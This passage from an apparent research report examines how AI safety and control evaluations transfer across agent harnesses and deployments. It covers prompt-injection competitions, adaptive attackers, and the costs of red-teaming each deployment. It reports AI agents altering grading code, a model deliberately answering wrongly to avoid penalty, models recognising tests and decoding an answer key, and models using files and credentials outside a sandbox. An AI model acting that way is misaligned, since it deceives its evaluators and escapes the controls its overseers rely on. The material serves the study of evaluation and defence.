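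*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found the same kind of reversal in agents that act as well as answer. It gave agents working email, files, web pages and simulated bank accounts, then exposed them to malicious users, planted instructions, corrupted memory and compromised add-ons. It tested eight models on the same tasks in three open-source harnesses. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

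| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | NanoClaw | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 62.3 | 71.7 | 67.3 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.0 | 43.8 | 55.4 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 54.2 | 51.6 | 58.6 | 7.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.3 | 50.8 | 51.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 51.4 | 47.3 | 47.8 | 4.1 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 52.4 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.5 | 45.2 | 47.5 | 2.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 40.4 | 41.7 | 38.0 | 3.7 |

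The three harnesses had almost the same average score, between 50.4 and 52.3. Five of the eight models varied by no more than about 4 points across harnesses. GLM-5 came first in every harness and GLM-4.7-Flash came last. Someone who tested these models only in OpenClaw would have been right about most of them.

They would have been badly wrong about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which ranked second of eight in OpenClaw and seventh in Hermes. A company moving from OpenClaw to Hermes would have gained 9.4 points with GLM-5 but lost 15.2 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It could not have predicted this from the OpenClaw scores.

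Some of that loss may not reflect extra harm, because in three of the four types of attack, only 60 per cent of the score depends on whether harm occurred. The rest is split evenly between whether the agent recognised the attack and whether it finished the legitimate task. Li and colleagues read the transcripts and traced part of DeepSeek's drop to Hermes's stricter tool permissions, which made the model's exploratory calls fail earlier and left more tasks unfinished.

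### What a single safety score is worth

If harnesses, benchmarks and question forms all shift the results, one remedy is to average over many of them and give each model a single score. Gringras used a statistic called the generalizability coefficient to estimate how reliable that score would be.

The idea is familiar from school examinations. Suppose several students each write several essays. Their average marks differ partly because some students write better than others, and partly because the topics happened to suit some of them. The coefficient is the share of the variation in average marks that comes from lasting differences between the students. With models in place of students, its usual form is

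G = V / (V + E),

where V is the variance that comes from lasting differences between models, and E is the variance that comes from the particular conditions of the test. If G is 1, a fresh set of conditions would put the models in the same order. If G is 0, the order only reflects the conditions that the evaluators happened to choose.

On the flattery questions, the models' ranking changed with the question format. In multiple-choice form, GPT-5.2 did best of five models, with 57.1 per cent against 42.1 per cent for Opus 4.6. In open form, Opus 4.6 did best, with 75.0 per cent against 60.0 per cent for GPT-5.2.

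For a composite of the four benchmarks, Gringras puts G at 0.251. On the usual reading, about three quarters of the variation in the composite score comes from the conditions and one quarter from the models. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.879, so the composite's reliability could be anywhere from useless to very good. The interval is probably this wide because the experiment compares only six models and four benchmarks, and thousands more questions of the same kind would not increase either number. A developer who wants to base a release decision on a single score therefore has no evidence here that the score is reliable, although the result does not prove that it is unreliable.

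A high coefficient would not be enough to certify a model either. In this form, the coefficient measures whether models keep the same ranking, which they could do even if every one of them became less safe.

The paper's breakdown of the variation in outcomes is weak evidence that harnesses matter little. The choice of harness explains 0.5 per cent of the variation and the choice of benchmark 15.1 per cent, but benchmarks differ in difficulty. When called directly, models gave the safe answer to 90.8 per cent of the bias questions and 33.8 per cent of the flattery questions. A gap that large reduces the harness's share of the variation without reducing its effect. The 0.5 per cent also leaves out effects that cancel out between models, as they did for Opus 4.6 and Llama 4.

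### When the attacker adapts

The questions in those benchmarks don't change in response to the model's answers. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, also used an attacker that adapts to those answers, and the differences between harnesses were much larger with that attacker.

They took 50 requests for help in making chemicals more harmful and gave them to four of OpenAI's GPT models, each on its own and then inside five harnesses built for scientific work. They tried every request in plain words, in two standard rewordings, and with an adaptive attack, in which a program revises the request in light of the model's earlier replies. A request counted as a success for the attacker if at least one of three attempts drew an answer that AI judges rated as harmful. These are the success rates of the adaptive attack, in per cent:

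| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 56 | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| In CACTUS | 36 | 60 | 66 | 24 |
| In ChemToolAgent | 76 | 60 | 42 | 26 |
| In Biomni | 76 | 56 | 50 | 28 |
| In STELLA | 62 | 54 | 50 | 30 |
| In DrugAgent | 58 | 38 | 28 | 8 |

If a developer had tested GPT-5.5 alone, seen the attack succeed on 2 per cent of requests, and certified that it would succeed on no more than 10 per cent, the claim would have been false in all five harnesses.

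The ranking of models can also change with the deployment. Tested alone, GPT-5.5 looks far safer than GPT-5.2, at 2 per cent against 56. Inside CACTUS, GPT-5.5 is the more dangerous model, at 60 per cent against 36, so an operator who had chosen it for its test results would have picked the wrong model for that harness.

With plain requests, which made no attempt to trick the model, the success rate stayed the same or fell in ten of the twenty combinations of model and harness. GPT-6-Luna got no worse in any harness. But GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 2 per cent to 20 per cent in ChemToolAgent, 24 per cent in Biomni and 72 per cent in DrugAgent.

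Results on plain requests also poorly predicted results under the adaptive attack. STELLA was no worse than the model alone on plain requests for any of the four models, so an evaluator who tested only those would have called it harmless. Under the adaptive attack, it raised GPT-5.5's rate by 52 points. For GPT-5.5, DrugAgent was the worst of the five harnesses on plain requests, at 50 per cent, and the best under the adaptive attack. Control evaluations also rely on an adversary that looks for weaknesses, so this gap between fixed and adaptive testing may be the study's most relevant finding for control.

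Tools are the most visible addition in a harness, but they may not be what changes the attack's success rate. When Lee and colleagues switched them off in Biomni, the adaptive attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded on 60 per cent of requests, compared with 56 per cent when they were on. Disabling STELLA's memory, or its external tools, changed the result by only 2 points. These were exploratory runs, and the parts of a harness are hard to separate. If the pattern holds, a certificate whose conditions list the permitted tools would miss the parts of the harness that affect the result. Other possible causes include the standing instructions and the repeated calls to the model.

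The study used only 50 requests, so a single request changes a result by 2 points. Lee and colleagues ran each adaptive attack only once because of the cost. All three judges were copies of GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, and the researchers left expert review of whether the harmful answers were correct to future work. These limitations could not plausibly account for the whole rise from 2 to 60 per cent, but they are a good reason not to rank harnesses that differ by a few points.

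### Effects that recur

Some effects were much more regular. The adaptive attack did better against the model in its harness in 19 of the 20 combinations. A reader could have predicted from the results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-Luna that GPT-6-Luna would get worse too, but not by how much, since its rate rose from 2 per cent to anywhere between 8 and 30 per cent.

Gringras found a similar regularity when six models answered 300 bias questions and 300 truthfulness questions through a chain of four calls, with only the wording of the review instructions changed. Bland instructions changed every model's bias score by less than 4 points. When the instructions told the model to hunt aggressively for bias, all six scored worse on bias, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points. Equivalent instructions about misconceptions improved truthfulness for all six, by between 0.4 and 18.7 points.

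The fall occurred because models told to look hard for bias became reluctant to answer. On passages that contained the answer, the share of replies saying that the passage didn't settle the question rose from 9.4 to 31.6 per cent. An operator who adds a stern warning to the standing instructions may get the same effect. These results are descriptive, because Gringras did not run the statistical tests planned for them.

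Harnesses can also make a model safer. CACTUS cut the success rate of one of the two rewordings by 6 to 14 points on each of the four GPT models, and it cut the adaptive attack's success rate on GPT-5.2 by 20 points.

*AgentCanary* tested twelve models against different types of attack, some of which were dangerous to almost all of them. On average, instructions planted in outside content led to an unsafe outcome 9 per cent of the time, and well-disguised malicious add-ons did so 62 per cent of the time. Better disguise lowered every model's safety score. A developer could reasonably use such a result to decide what to test first in a new deployment.

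Most of these patterns show one change having a similar effect on several models, but a certificate needs evidence that one model behaves similarly in several deployments. Li and colleagues ran the twelve-model comparison entirely in OpenClaw, so it doesn't show whether the order of threats would be the same in Hermes. The evidence for transfer between deployments is narrower, consisting mainly of the near-zero averages for ReAct and the critic, and the five models that scored about the same in three harnesses.

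Deployments can differ in more than their harness. In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen changed one rule in a set of multi-agent games, and fatality shifted by 22 to 58 percentage points. An operator who runs several agents together sets rules of this kind, perhaps without thinking about safety. Chen declines to apply the numbers to another deployment, and shifts this large are a good reason not to.

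### A model that works against its safeguards

In all these experiments, something other than a scheming model causes the failure. Gringras measured bias, truthfulness, flattery and refusal of the wrong requests, and states explicitly that the study did not cover deceptive behaviour. Lee and colleagues measured whether a model gives in to a user with bad intentions. *AgentCanary* covers manipulation by outsiders and mistakes that agents make unprompted, and Chen's games measure how a group behaves.

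This difference from a control evaluation makes some of the most alarming numbers less relevant. GPT-5.5's rise from 2 per cent to 60 per cent mostly reflects a change in how readily it complies, and a red team's model is already willing. A harness that makes a model more willing therefore does not weaken a good control result. On this reasoning, a control evaluation might carry over to a new deployment better than a test of refusals does, provided that the barriers and monitoring stay the same.

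But a harness also changes what a model can do. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 fifty difficult science questions. It answered 62 per cent correctly on its own, 76 per cent in STELLA and 28 per cent in DrugAgent. An evaluator who had tested GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent would have seen a much weaker adversary than the one an operator would face in STELLA.

A safeguard that helps one model may not help another. Li and colleagues added three open-source defence programs to OpenClaw and ran five models with each. The program called Shield raised Qwen3.5-35B's score from 41.5 to 49.5 but slightly lowered GLM-5's, from 61.6 to 60.8. Another, SecureClaw, lowered MiniMax-M2.5's from 47.6 to 44.0. With GLM-5, Shield cut the rate of unsafe outcomes caused by planted instructions from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 96.1 to 85.1 per cent. An operator might well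 switch off a defence that spoils about one task in ten, and a certificate that depended on it would then no longer apply. These programs were defending against outsiders, which is a different test from defending against a hostile model.

The experiments on harnesses also leave out human reviewers. Researchers used programs to score the answers and actions, so the experiments didn't test how a reviewer might handle an alarm overnight or approve a payment without checking it. Real operators staff these reviews differently, and those differences may matter more than the choice between OpenClaw and Hermes.

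A direct test of transfer would repeat one control evaluation in many operators' environments, with the same model and a comparable forbidden outcome in each. The red team would have to study each environment afresh. If it replayed one attack everywhere, a low success rate might mean only that the attack suited the first environment, just as plain requests made STELLA look harmless.

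## Standard test suites as a substitute

Nobody can run a control evaluation on every operator's system, so a developer might put each model through a standard test suite instead. A suite is a fixed set of simulated environments, each with its own tasks, tools and forbidden outcome, and a fixed set of attacks to try in them. A model's score is the share of attacks that succeed. The score would substitute for testing each deployment, and operators could look it up.

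A standard suite also takes less work than testing each deployment separately. A suite with 4,700 attacks takes 4,700 runs, however many customers the model has. In the hypothetical case, showing that the failure rate is below 1 per cent in each of the 5,000 deployments would take about 1.5 million attempts, and the red team would have to study every system first.

Two models are easier to compare if their developers use the same test than if each developer designs its own. The industry has only partly achieved this comparability so far. VentureBeat compared developers' disclosures and found safety measures that one company published and its rivals did not.

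Anyone with access to a standard test suite can repeat the test, and the developer can rerun it after every update. If a model's score worsens from one run to the next, something has probably gone wrong, even if nobody knows what the score means for a particular operator. Such regression testing is probably the best reason to have suites, because it doesn't require any conclusions about untested deployments.

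### The 2025 competition and its benchmark

The largest public source of attacks for such a suite is a competition that Gray Swan, a security firm, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people, competing for $171,800 in prizes, made about 1.8 million attempts to break agents built on 22 models. The organisers wrote 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the attacker tried to make a medical assistant disclose another patient's records.

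The attacks were prompt injections, inputs designed to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. About 62,000 attempts, or 3.4 per cent, succeeded. The organisers' rates are higher because they count sessions instead of attempts. Attackers who talked to the agent directly succeeded in 5.7 per cent of sessions, and those who planted instructions in material the agent would read succeeded in 27.1 per cent. Every model committed, at least once, each violation the organisers tested it for.

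The organisers then built a benchmark from the successful attacks, taking up to five for each combination of model and scenario. They ran these 4,700 attacks on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, models broke the rules in 20 to 60 per cent of scenarios, and with ten attacks most models came close to 100 per cent. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

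The attackers here are outsiders, not the model itself, so a control suite would need different attacks. It would still have the same problem of predicting what happens in deployments it doesn't cover.

### What later models score

Developers have since replaced nearly all of those models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up competition in which attackers had a harder task, because the agent also had to hide the harm from its user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

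Anthropic included the 2025 benchmark in its system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Opus 4.5. A single strong attack on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 4.7 per cent of the time against Opus 4.5, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6 per cent with ten attempts and 63 per cent with a hundred. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92 per cent.

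If each attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance of success, at least one in a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99 per cent of the time. The measured figure was 63 per cent, which suggests that some scenarios are far harder to break than others. The average would badly understate the risk for an operator whose system resembles one of the easily broken scenarios.

The newest attack success rates are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports rates after 15 attempts of 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 2.0 per cent for Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded. These figures come from a different Gray Swan test that covers only planted instructions, so comparing the earlier 33.6 per cent after ten attempts with 2.0 per cent after 15 overstates the improvement by an unknown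 amount.

A fixed test suite can reveal effects that nobody would otherwise have a reason to investigate, as it did with Claude Opus 4.6. A forum post, *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, reports that the attack success rate on Gray Swan's prompt-injection benchmark rose from 14.8 to 21.7 per cent when Anthropic turned on extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. Anthropic did not see the effect in its other prompt-injection tests and was still investigating it.

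### Why failed attacks prove less than successful ones

In both competitions, attacks carried over from one model to another, mostly from stronger models to weaker ones. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

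Attacks also carried over between tasks. In 2025, one attack, with only the request changed, caused violations in 58 per cent of scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. In the later competition, a group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

A standard test suite can give good evidence that an untested deployment is unsafe. If the same attack works on two models across 21 unrelated scenarios, the weakness it exploits probably lies in both models and not in any one environment, so a developer should expect it in deployments that nobody has tested.

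Resisting a standard set of attacks doesn't show that a model is secure. If 4,700 known attacks fail against a new model, evaluators have ruled out only those attacks under the test conditions, and an attacker can use another. Some of the 4,700 might even work on another attempt, because some successful attacks in the second competition failed when Dziemian and colleagues repeated them on the same model. The organisers also give each developer the attacks that succeeded against its models, to help make them more robust. A later model may therefore do well on the old attacks because its developer trained it to resist them.

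*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) describes 40 attempts to reproduce well-known published attacks on newer models. None worked, although one of the techniques had originally succeeded 98 per cent of the time against GPT-4o. By the rule of three, this would put the success rate below 7.5 per cent, but only for the kinds of attack tried.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker on three recent models and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five AI judges agreed. The attacker's success rate reached double digits against each model in at least one part of the campaign. Nearly all the confirmed successes came from attacks that the attacker rewrote after the model refused. The two studies tested different models and different kinds of harm, so their rates are not comparable. However, a test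 suite made up of old attacks would have missed most of what the adaptive attacker found.

Attack success rates also depend on how many turns an attacker gets. VentureBeat cites a test of GPT-5.2 by the security company Promptfoo in which attempts to draw out forbidden content succeeded 4.3 per cent of the time at baseline and 78.5 per cent over several turns. Dziemian and colleagues gave attackers a single turn, and they describe their results as an upper limit on single-turn vulnerability only.

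### Threats the suite leaves out

A test suite's designers decide which harms to look for, and its scores can't reflect harms they left out. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, uses the term "threat-model coverage gap" for the difference between the population a test was written for and the population that uses the system. A threat model is a list of the harms, attacks and circumstances that a test accounts for.

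For about two decades, academic cryptographers judged a system by the strength of its mathematics. In 1993 the security researcher Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines, which were then among the largest uses of cryptography. Almost all the thieves had exploited faulty implementations, mistakes in how banks set up the machines, and the habits of staff, rather than breaking the mathematics. The proofs were correct but did not cover the parts of the system through which the banks lost money.

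The medical case is the pulse oximeter, which clips onto a finger and estimates how much oxygen is in the blood. Manufacturers calibrated these devices mostly on people with light skin. In 2020, after decades of clinical use, researchers reported that the devices gave normal readings despite dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. Other researchers had described the effect in 2005, but nobody had fixed it.

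Cash machines are the closer parallel to operators' deployments. Experts examine a model closely before release, as they did the machines' cryptography, but each operator decides on permissions and staffing, much as each bank once did. The oximeter better illustrates the risk of relying on averages, because a device can be accurate for most patients and dangerous for a group left out of its calibration.

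In a small test, Gaikwad also gave 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, in English and in machine translations into five other languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English. In the other languages it gave 35 in 375 attempts, or 9.3 per cent, with the highest rates in Swahili and Bengali, at 10.7 per cent each. An operator serving customers in Swahili could not have predicted this from the English score.

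The evidence is thin. A program judged the answers, and no native speaker checked them. The 375 attempts are the same 75 requests translated five times, so they are not independent, which makes the gap less certain than Gaikwad's significance test implies. The experiment still works as an existence proof, which is how Gaikwad describes it.

Developers can add missing threats to the suite as incidents reveal them. Gaikwad accepts that this helps, and points out that an earlier study found a 79 per cent success rate for such attacks on GPT-4 in 2023. But incident databases draw mostly on English-language news, so harms to people whom that news rarely covers are slow to reach the suite. Gaikwad proposes bringing in evaluators from outside the developers' circle and publishing, with every benchmark, a list of the languages, jurisdictions and settings it leaves out. For a control suite, that list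 might include the tools and oversight arrangements missing from every test environment.

### What a score hides

Even when a suite covers the right threat, a pass or fail may have little to do with safety. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect cases in which agents found the answers online, altered the code that graded them, or failed because a tool was broken. They argue that evaluators have to read the records of what an agent saw, thought and did.

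Kirgis and colleagues' main example is τ-Bench Airline, a benchmark in which an agent handles customer-service requests for an airline under a written policy. They examined the records of 13 models and found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks, such as ambiguous instructions or reference answers that broke the airline's policy. The usual score is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly in all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks raised the average score from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent.

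They then took 13 of the sound tasks, in which a simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids, and counted how often the agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same overall score, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade. An airline choosing by overall score would have had no reason to prefer either model.

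A safety suite can err in the opposite direction. If an agent crashes before it reaches the planted instruction, the attack fails and the agent's score improves. An operator with a more reliable harness would then see failures that the suite missed. Records of the run can show that the agent never reached the instruction, if they include all of the agent's input.

Kirgis and colleagues answer several objections to their proposal. One is that reading long records requires AI judges, which make mistakes. They reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a record is much easier than doing the original task, and that evaluators should check the judges against human readers. Another objection is that designers should simply write better benchmarks, to which they reply that designers can't foresee every shortcut an agent will take. Both replies seem right, but reading the records only improves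 what evaluators know about the environments in the suite.

### When the model recognises the suite

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will get a score that overstates its safety in use, and a fixed suite is easier to recognise than a new one. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* summarises an Anthropic report on a test of finding obscure facts on the web. In two runs among 1,266 problems, the model guessed that it might be in an evaluation, worked out which one, and found and decoded the answer key. The test measured ability rather than safety, but the same skill would let a model recognise a safety suite.

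Evaluators can count how often a model mentions in its reasoning that it may be in a test, but a low count does not establish that the model is unaware of being tested. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes a passage from the model's system card in which Anthropic reports an improvement on this measure over Opus 4.5. Anthropic adds that other analysis suggests the model can often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic again called rates of evaluation awareness significant and said that the model did not always mention it.

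Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, more often voiced suspicion of being tested than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

This complicates some otherwise encouraging numbers. Anthropic put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosed environment for running an agent. It counted how often they used files or credentials from outside it:

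| Model | Scenarios in which it went outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 has the lowest rate but also voices the most suspicion that it is being tested, so some of its restraint may be a response to the test. Opus 5.5 did almost as well while voicing less suspicion, so suspicion is unlikely to explain the whole fall, unless Opus 5.5 was equally suspicious and did not voice it. The published rates can't show how much of the improvement would persist in an operator's system.

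This problem affects control evaluations less than tests of a model's inclinations, because the red team tells the model to attack. A model that recognises the test could still attack badly on purpose, making the safeguards look stronger than they are. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case where OpenAI's o3 model reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid being penalised for doing too well.

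### Rotating, realistic and adaptive suites

Defenders of test suites have answers to most of these problems. Designers can keep some environments secret and replace them regularly, so developers can't train on them and models are less likely to recognise them. Gray Swan keeps most of its attacks private, and Dziemian and colleagues plan new scenarios and new models for each competition.

Rotating the tests makes scores harder to compare over time. Anthropic assessed Sonnet 5's resistance to prompt injection partly on a new benchmark, so its result may not be comparable with older ones. Evaluators could run the old and new versions side by side on a few models to see how the scores correspond, though this requires keeping old models available.

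Evaluators can also build tests from real use. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT 5.5*, OpenAI checked GPT-5.5 on a sample resembling real user traffic. Such a test is more likely to represent deployment than a standard suite, and models should find it harder to recognise as a test. However, it represents current customers, and ordinary traffic contains few determined attacks. Dziemian and colleagues based their coding scenarios on authentic transcripts. Attacks succeeded 2.51 per cent of the time in those scenarios, compared with 4.82 per cent in scenarios with other tools. If the transcripts resembled the models' safety training, as they suggest is possible, the realism made the test easier for the models.

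Adaptive testers deal with the problem of old attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to train and test its models. In one exercise, the researchers gave GPT-Red the scenario from the second Gray Swan competition and measured its success rate as the number of attempts grew. Because OpenAI's models had trained against versions of GPT-Red, they might have learned to resist that attacker in particular, so the researchers also tested them with human attacks kept out of training. GPT-5.6 did better than earlier OpenAI models on all the tests.

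Anthropic's card for Opus 4.8 lists adaptive attackers and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding weaknesses, alongside the fixed benchmark. This combination is sensible because the fixed benchmark shows change over time and adaptive testing can uncover new failures. But an adaptive attacker pursues only the forbidden outcomes it was given.

A model that does well against one threat may also do less well against another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. When Anthropic tested it as an agent without the extra safeguards used in production, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

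### Checking a suite against real deployments

These improvements make it more plausible that a suite predicts failures elsewhere, but evaluators would still have to measure whether it does. They would first finalize the suite and record several models' scores on it. They would then randomly sample operators' deployments that were not used to design the suite, and measure how often each model fails there, using a red team that adapts to each system. Finally, they would compare these failure rates with the suite scores.

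The simplest comparison is a correlation, which is 1 if failures outside the suite rise exactly in line with failures inside it and 0 if there is no such pattern. The estimate is very uncertain with few models. A correlation of 0.8 across ten models, for example, has a usual 95 per cent interval of about 0.34 to 0.95, so the true correlation could be anything from weak to nearly perfect.

A high correlation between suite and deployment results would not be enough for a certificate. Suppose attacks succeed against three models on 1, 2 and 3 per cent of attempts in the suite, and on 10, 20 and 30 per cent in deployments. The correlation is 1, and an operator could safely use the suite to choose between the models. But a certificate that repeated the suite's figures would understate the risk tenfold. The evaluators would also have to publish the actual failure rates and how far individual deployments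 differed from the prediction.

The second competition gives some indication of how much they might deviate. Across all models, attacks succeeded less often on agents that used a computer's screen and mouse (3.13 per cent) than on agents that called other tools (4.82 per cent). The order was reversed for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 16.2 against 8.9 per cent, and for Opus 4.5, at 1.1 against 0.6 per cent. Someone who had only the tool-calling scores and the average pattern would have predicted lower rates for both models on computer use, but the rates were nearly twice as high.

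The number of attempts needed for a proper validation looks manageable. Testing ten models in 59 deployments, with 300 attempts in each, would take 177,000 attempts, about a tenth of the number the public made in the 2025 competition. Getting access would be harder, since operators would have to let a red team attack copies of their systems running models they might not use. The validation would also have to be repeated, because a relation measured on today's models could fail to hold for a later one that is better at recognising the suite.

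Nobody seems to have published such a validation for either Gray Swan benchmark, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading their success rates as measures of security in real deployments. The closest work may be in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment on internal traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent. Such a forecast can be checked against what the model later does. But it concerns the developer's own coding work, so even a very accurate one would leave the 3,000 payment assistants in the invented case untested.

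## Red-teaming every deployment

Attacking each of the 3,000 payment assistants is the most direct way to find out whether they are safe. Each result would apply to the operator's own system, so nobody would have to argue that a stand-in or a test suite resembled it. This approach would also follow Chen's rule that evaluators can reuse their procedure in a new deployment but not their numbers.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and sells insurance for them, agrees that testing the model is not enough. In its July 2026 *Response to Consultation*, AIUC told the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that assessing the underlying model alone cannot establish whether a bank has its own agent under proper control. AIUC acknowledges that it has a commercial interest in assessing agents, but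 the experiments on harnesses support its point.

### What one test involves

To test a payment assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and pays them from the operator's account, the testers start with an inventory of the model version, the standing instructions, the tools, the accounts and credentials the agent uses, its memory, and the points at which a person has to approve its actions. Anything missing from the inventory will probably go untested. The operator then uses the inventory to write down the limits within which the agent may work, which AIUC calls an operating envelope. This assistant might be allowed to pay existing suppliers up to £5,000 an invoice, but not to add a new supplier.

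The testers and the operator then agree on a threat model. AIUC suggests asking how much money the agent can move and how quickly, how many sensitive records it can read, and how long staff would take to notice a mistake and reverse it. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, argue that technical staff should not do this kind of work alone, because specialists in the field can better judge the real-world effects. For instance, an accountant knows which wrong payments the company could recover. For a control evaluation, the threat model must include the model itself as a possible attacker.

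Next, the testers build a safe copy of the environment with the same permissions and monitoring, but with dummy accounts in place of real ones. OWASP, a security non-profit, has a guide for companies that buy AI red-teaming. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, OWASP advises buyers to expect a sandbox in which destructive actions do no damage, and logs detailed enough to replay an attack.

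People are harder to copy than software. AIUC wants testers to check that staff can pause an agent or revoke its access, and the obvious way to test the night shift is to raise an alarm at night. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx similarly argues in Professional Security that a company that can't say who would stop its agent at 2 a.m. is running an experiment in production.

The red team studies the copy and attacks it, as in any control evaluation. It also attacks a version with an important safeguard switched off, which serves as Kaur's positive control.

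The testers score the runs by searching the records for the forbidden outcome. AIUC recommends relying on records of what the agent received, which tools it called, what people approved and what resulted. It recommends treating the model's own account of its reasoning as unverified. That is sensible in a control evaluation, because the model playing the adversary has an incentive to write a misleading account.

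The operator then fixes the weaknesses, and the testers check that the fixes work and have not created new problems. Majumdar and colleagues write that red-teaming becomes a performance without this step.

After that, someone has to decide which changes require a new test. AIUC's list includes new models, instructions, data sources, tools, permissions, approval limits, monitoring, hosting and customers, as well as new threats, which can appear even when the deployment hasn't changed. To limit the work, AIUC prefers to retest only the affected parts if the operator can show that the rest is unaffected. This seems feasible for a lower payment limit but is much harder for a new model, because every earlier result depended on the old one. It is also hard for new instructions, since changing the wording alone shifted the models' scores in Gringras's experiments.

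Most steps need help from both companies:

| Step | What the operator provides | What the developer provides |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Access to the harness, the permissions and the staff rota | The exact model version and any safeguards on its own servers |
| Threat model | Knowledge of which losses would matter | Findings from its own control evaluation |
| Safe copy | Software, dummy data and staff time | Access to the model for testing |
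| Adversarial runs | Permission to attack the copy | A version of the model that is willing to attack |
| Scoring | Logs of tool calls and approvals | Records from its own monitors |
| Repair | Changes to permissions, monitoring or staffing | Changes to the model or its filters |
| New test | Notice of changes to the deployment | Notice of changes to the model |

An operator could hire an outside firm to do most of this without the developer. But an ordinary commercial model may refuse to attack its operator's systems, and the operator usually can't retrain it. Without the developer's help, the firm may end up testing how well the system resists outsiders, which is not a control evaluation.

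### What 5,000 tests would cost

If one test takes 40 hours of expert work, one round for all 5,000 operators takes 200,000 hours, or about 111 person-years at 1,800 working hours a year. A simple chatbot might need less time, and a general assistant with access to email, files and a command line could easily need more.

Spread across the operators, that is one working week each. If an expert costs $200 an hour, again an assumption, each operator pays $8,000. Companies that spend $100,000 a year or more on a model could afford this once. The expense comes from repeating it:

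| Testing over one year | Expert hours | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| One full test per operator | 200,000 | 111 |
| One full test, then a 10-hour partial test in each of the other 11 months | 750,000 | 417 |
| A full test every month | 2,400,000 | 1,333 |

An operator can choose when to change its own tools, but when the developer releases a new model, all 5,000 tests have to be repeated at once. Anthropic went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 between June and November 2026, with one version in between. To finish a round of tests in four weeks, the testing firms would need 1,250 people working on nothing else. Until their tests are done, operators must either stay on the old model, which may have weaknesses the new one fixes, or run a model that nobody has tested in their setting.

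Forty hours also leaves little time for repeated attempts. Showing a failure rate below 1 per cent takes 300 attempts without a failure, so the expert would have eight minutes for each, even if they did nothing else all week. If the attempts built on one another, Kaur would count the whole week as a single trial. The 40-hour figure is realistic only if programs make most of the attempts.

### Automated red teams

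A tester can run many copies of an attack program at once, around the clock. People still have to compile the inventory, write the threat model, set up the safe copy and check the results. If those tasks took ten hours per deployment, one round for 5,000 operators would take 50,000 hours, or about 28 person-years.

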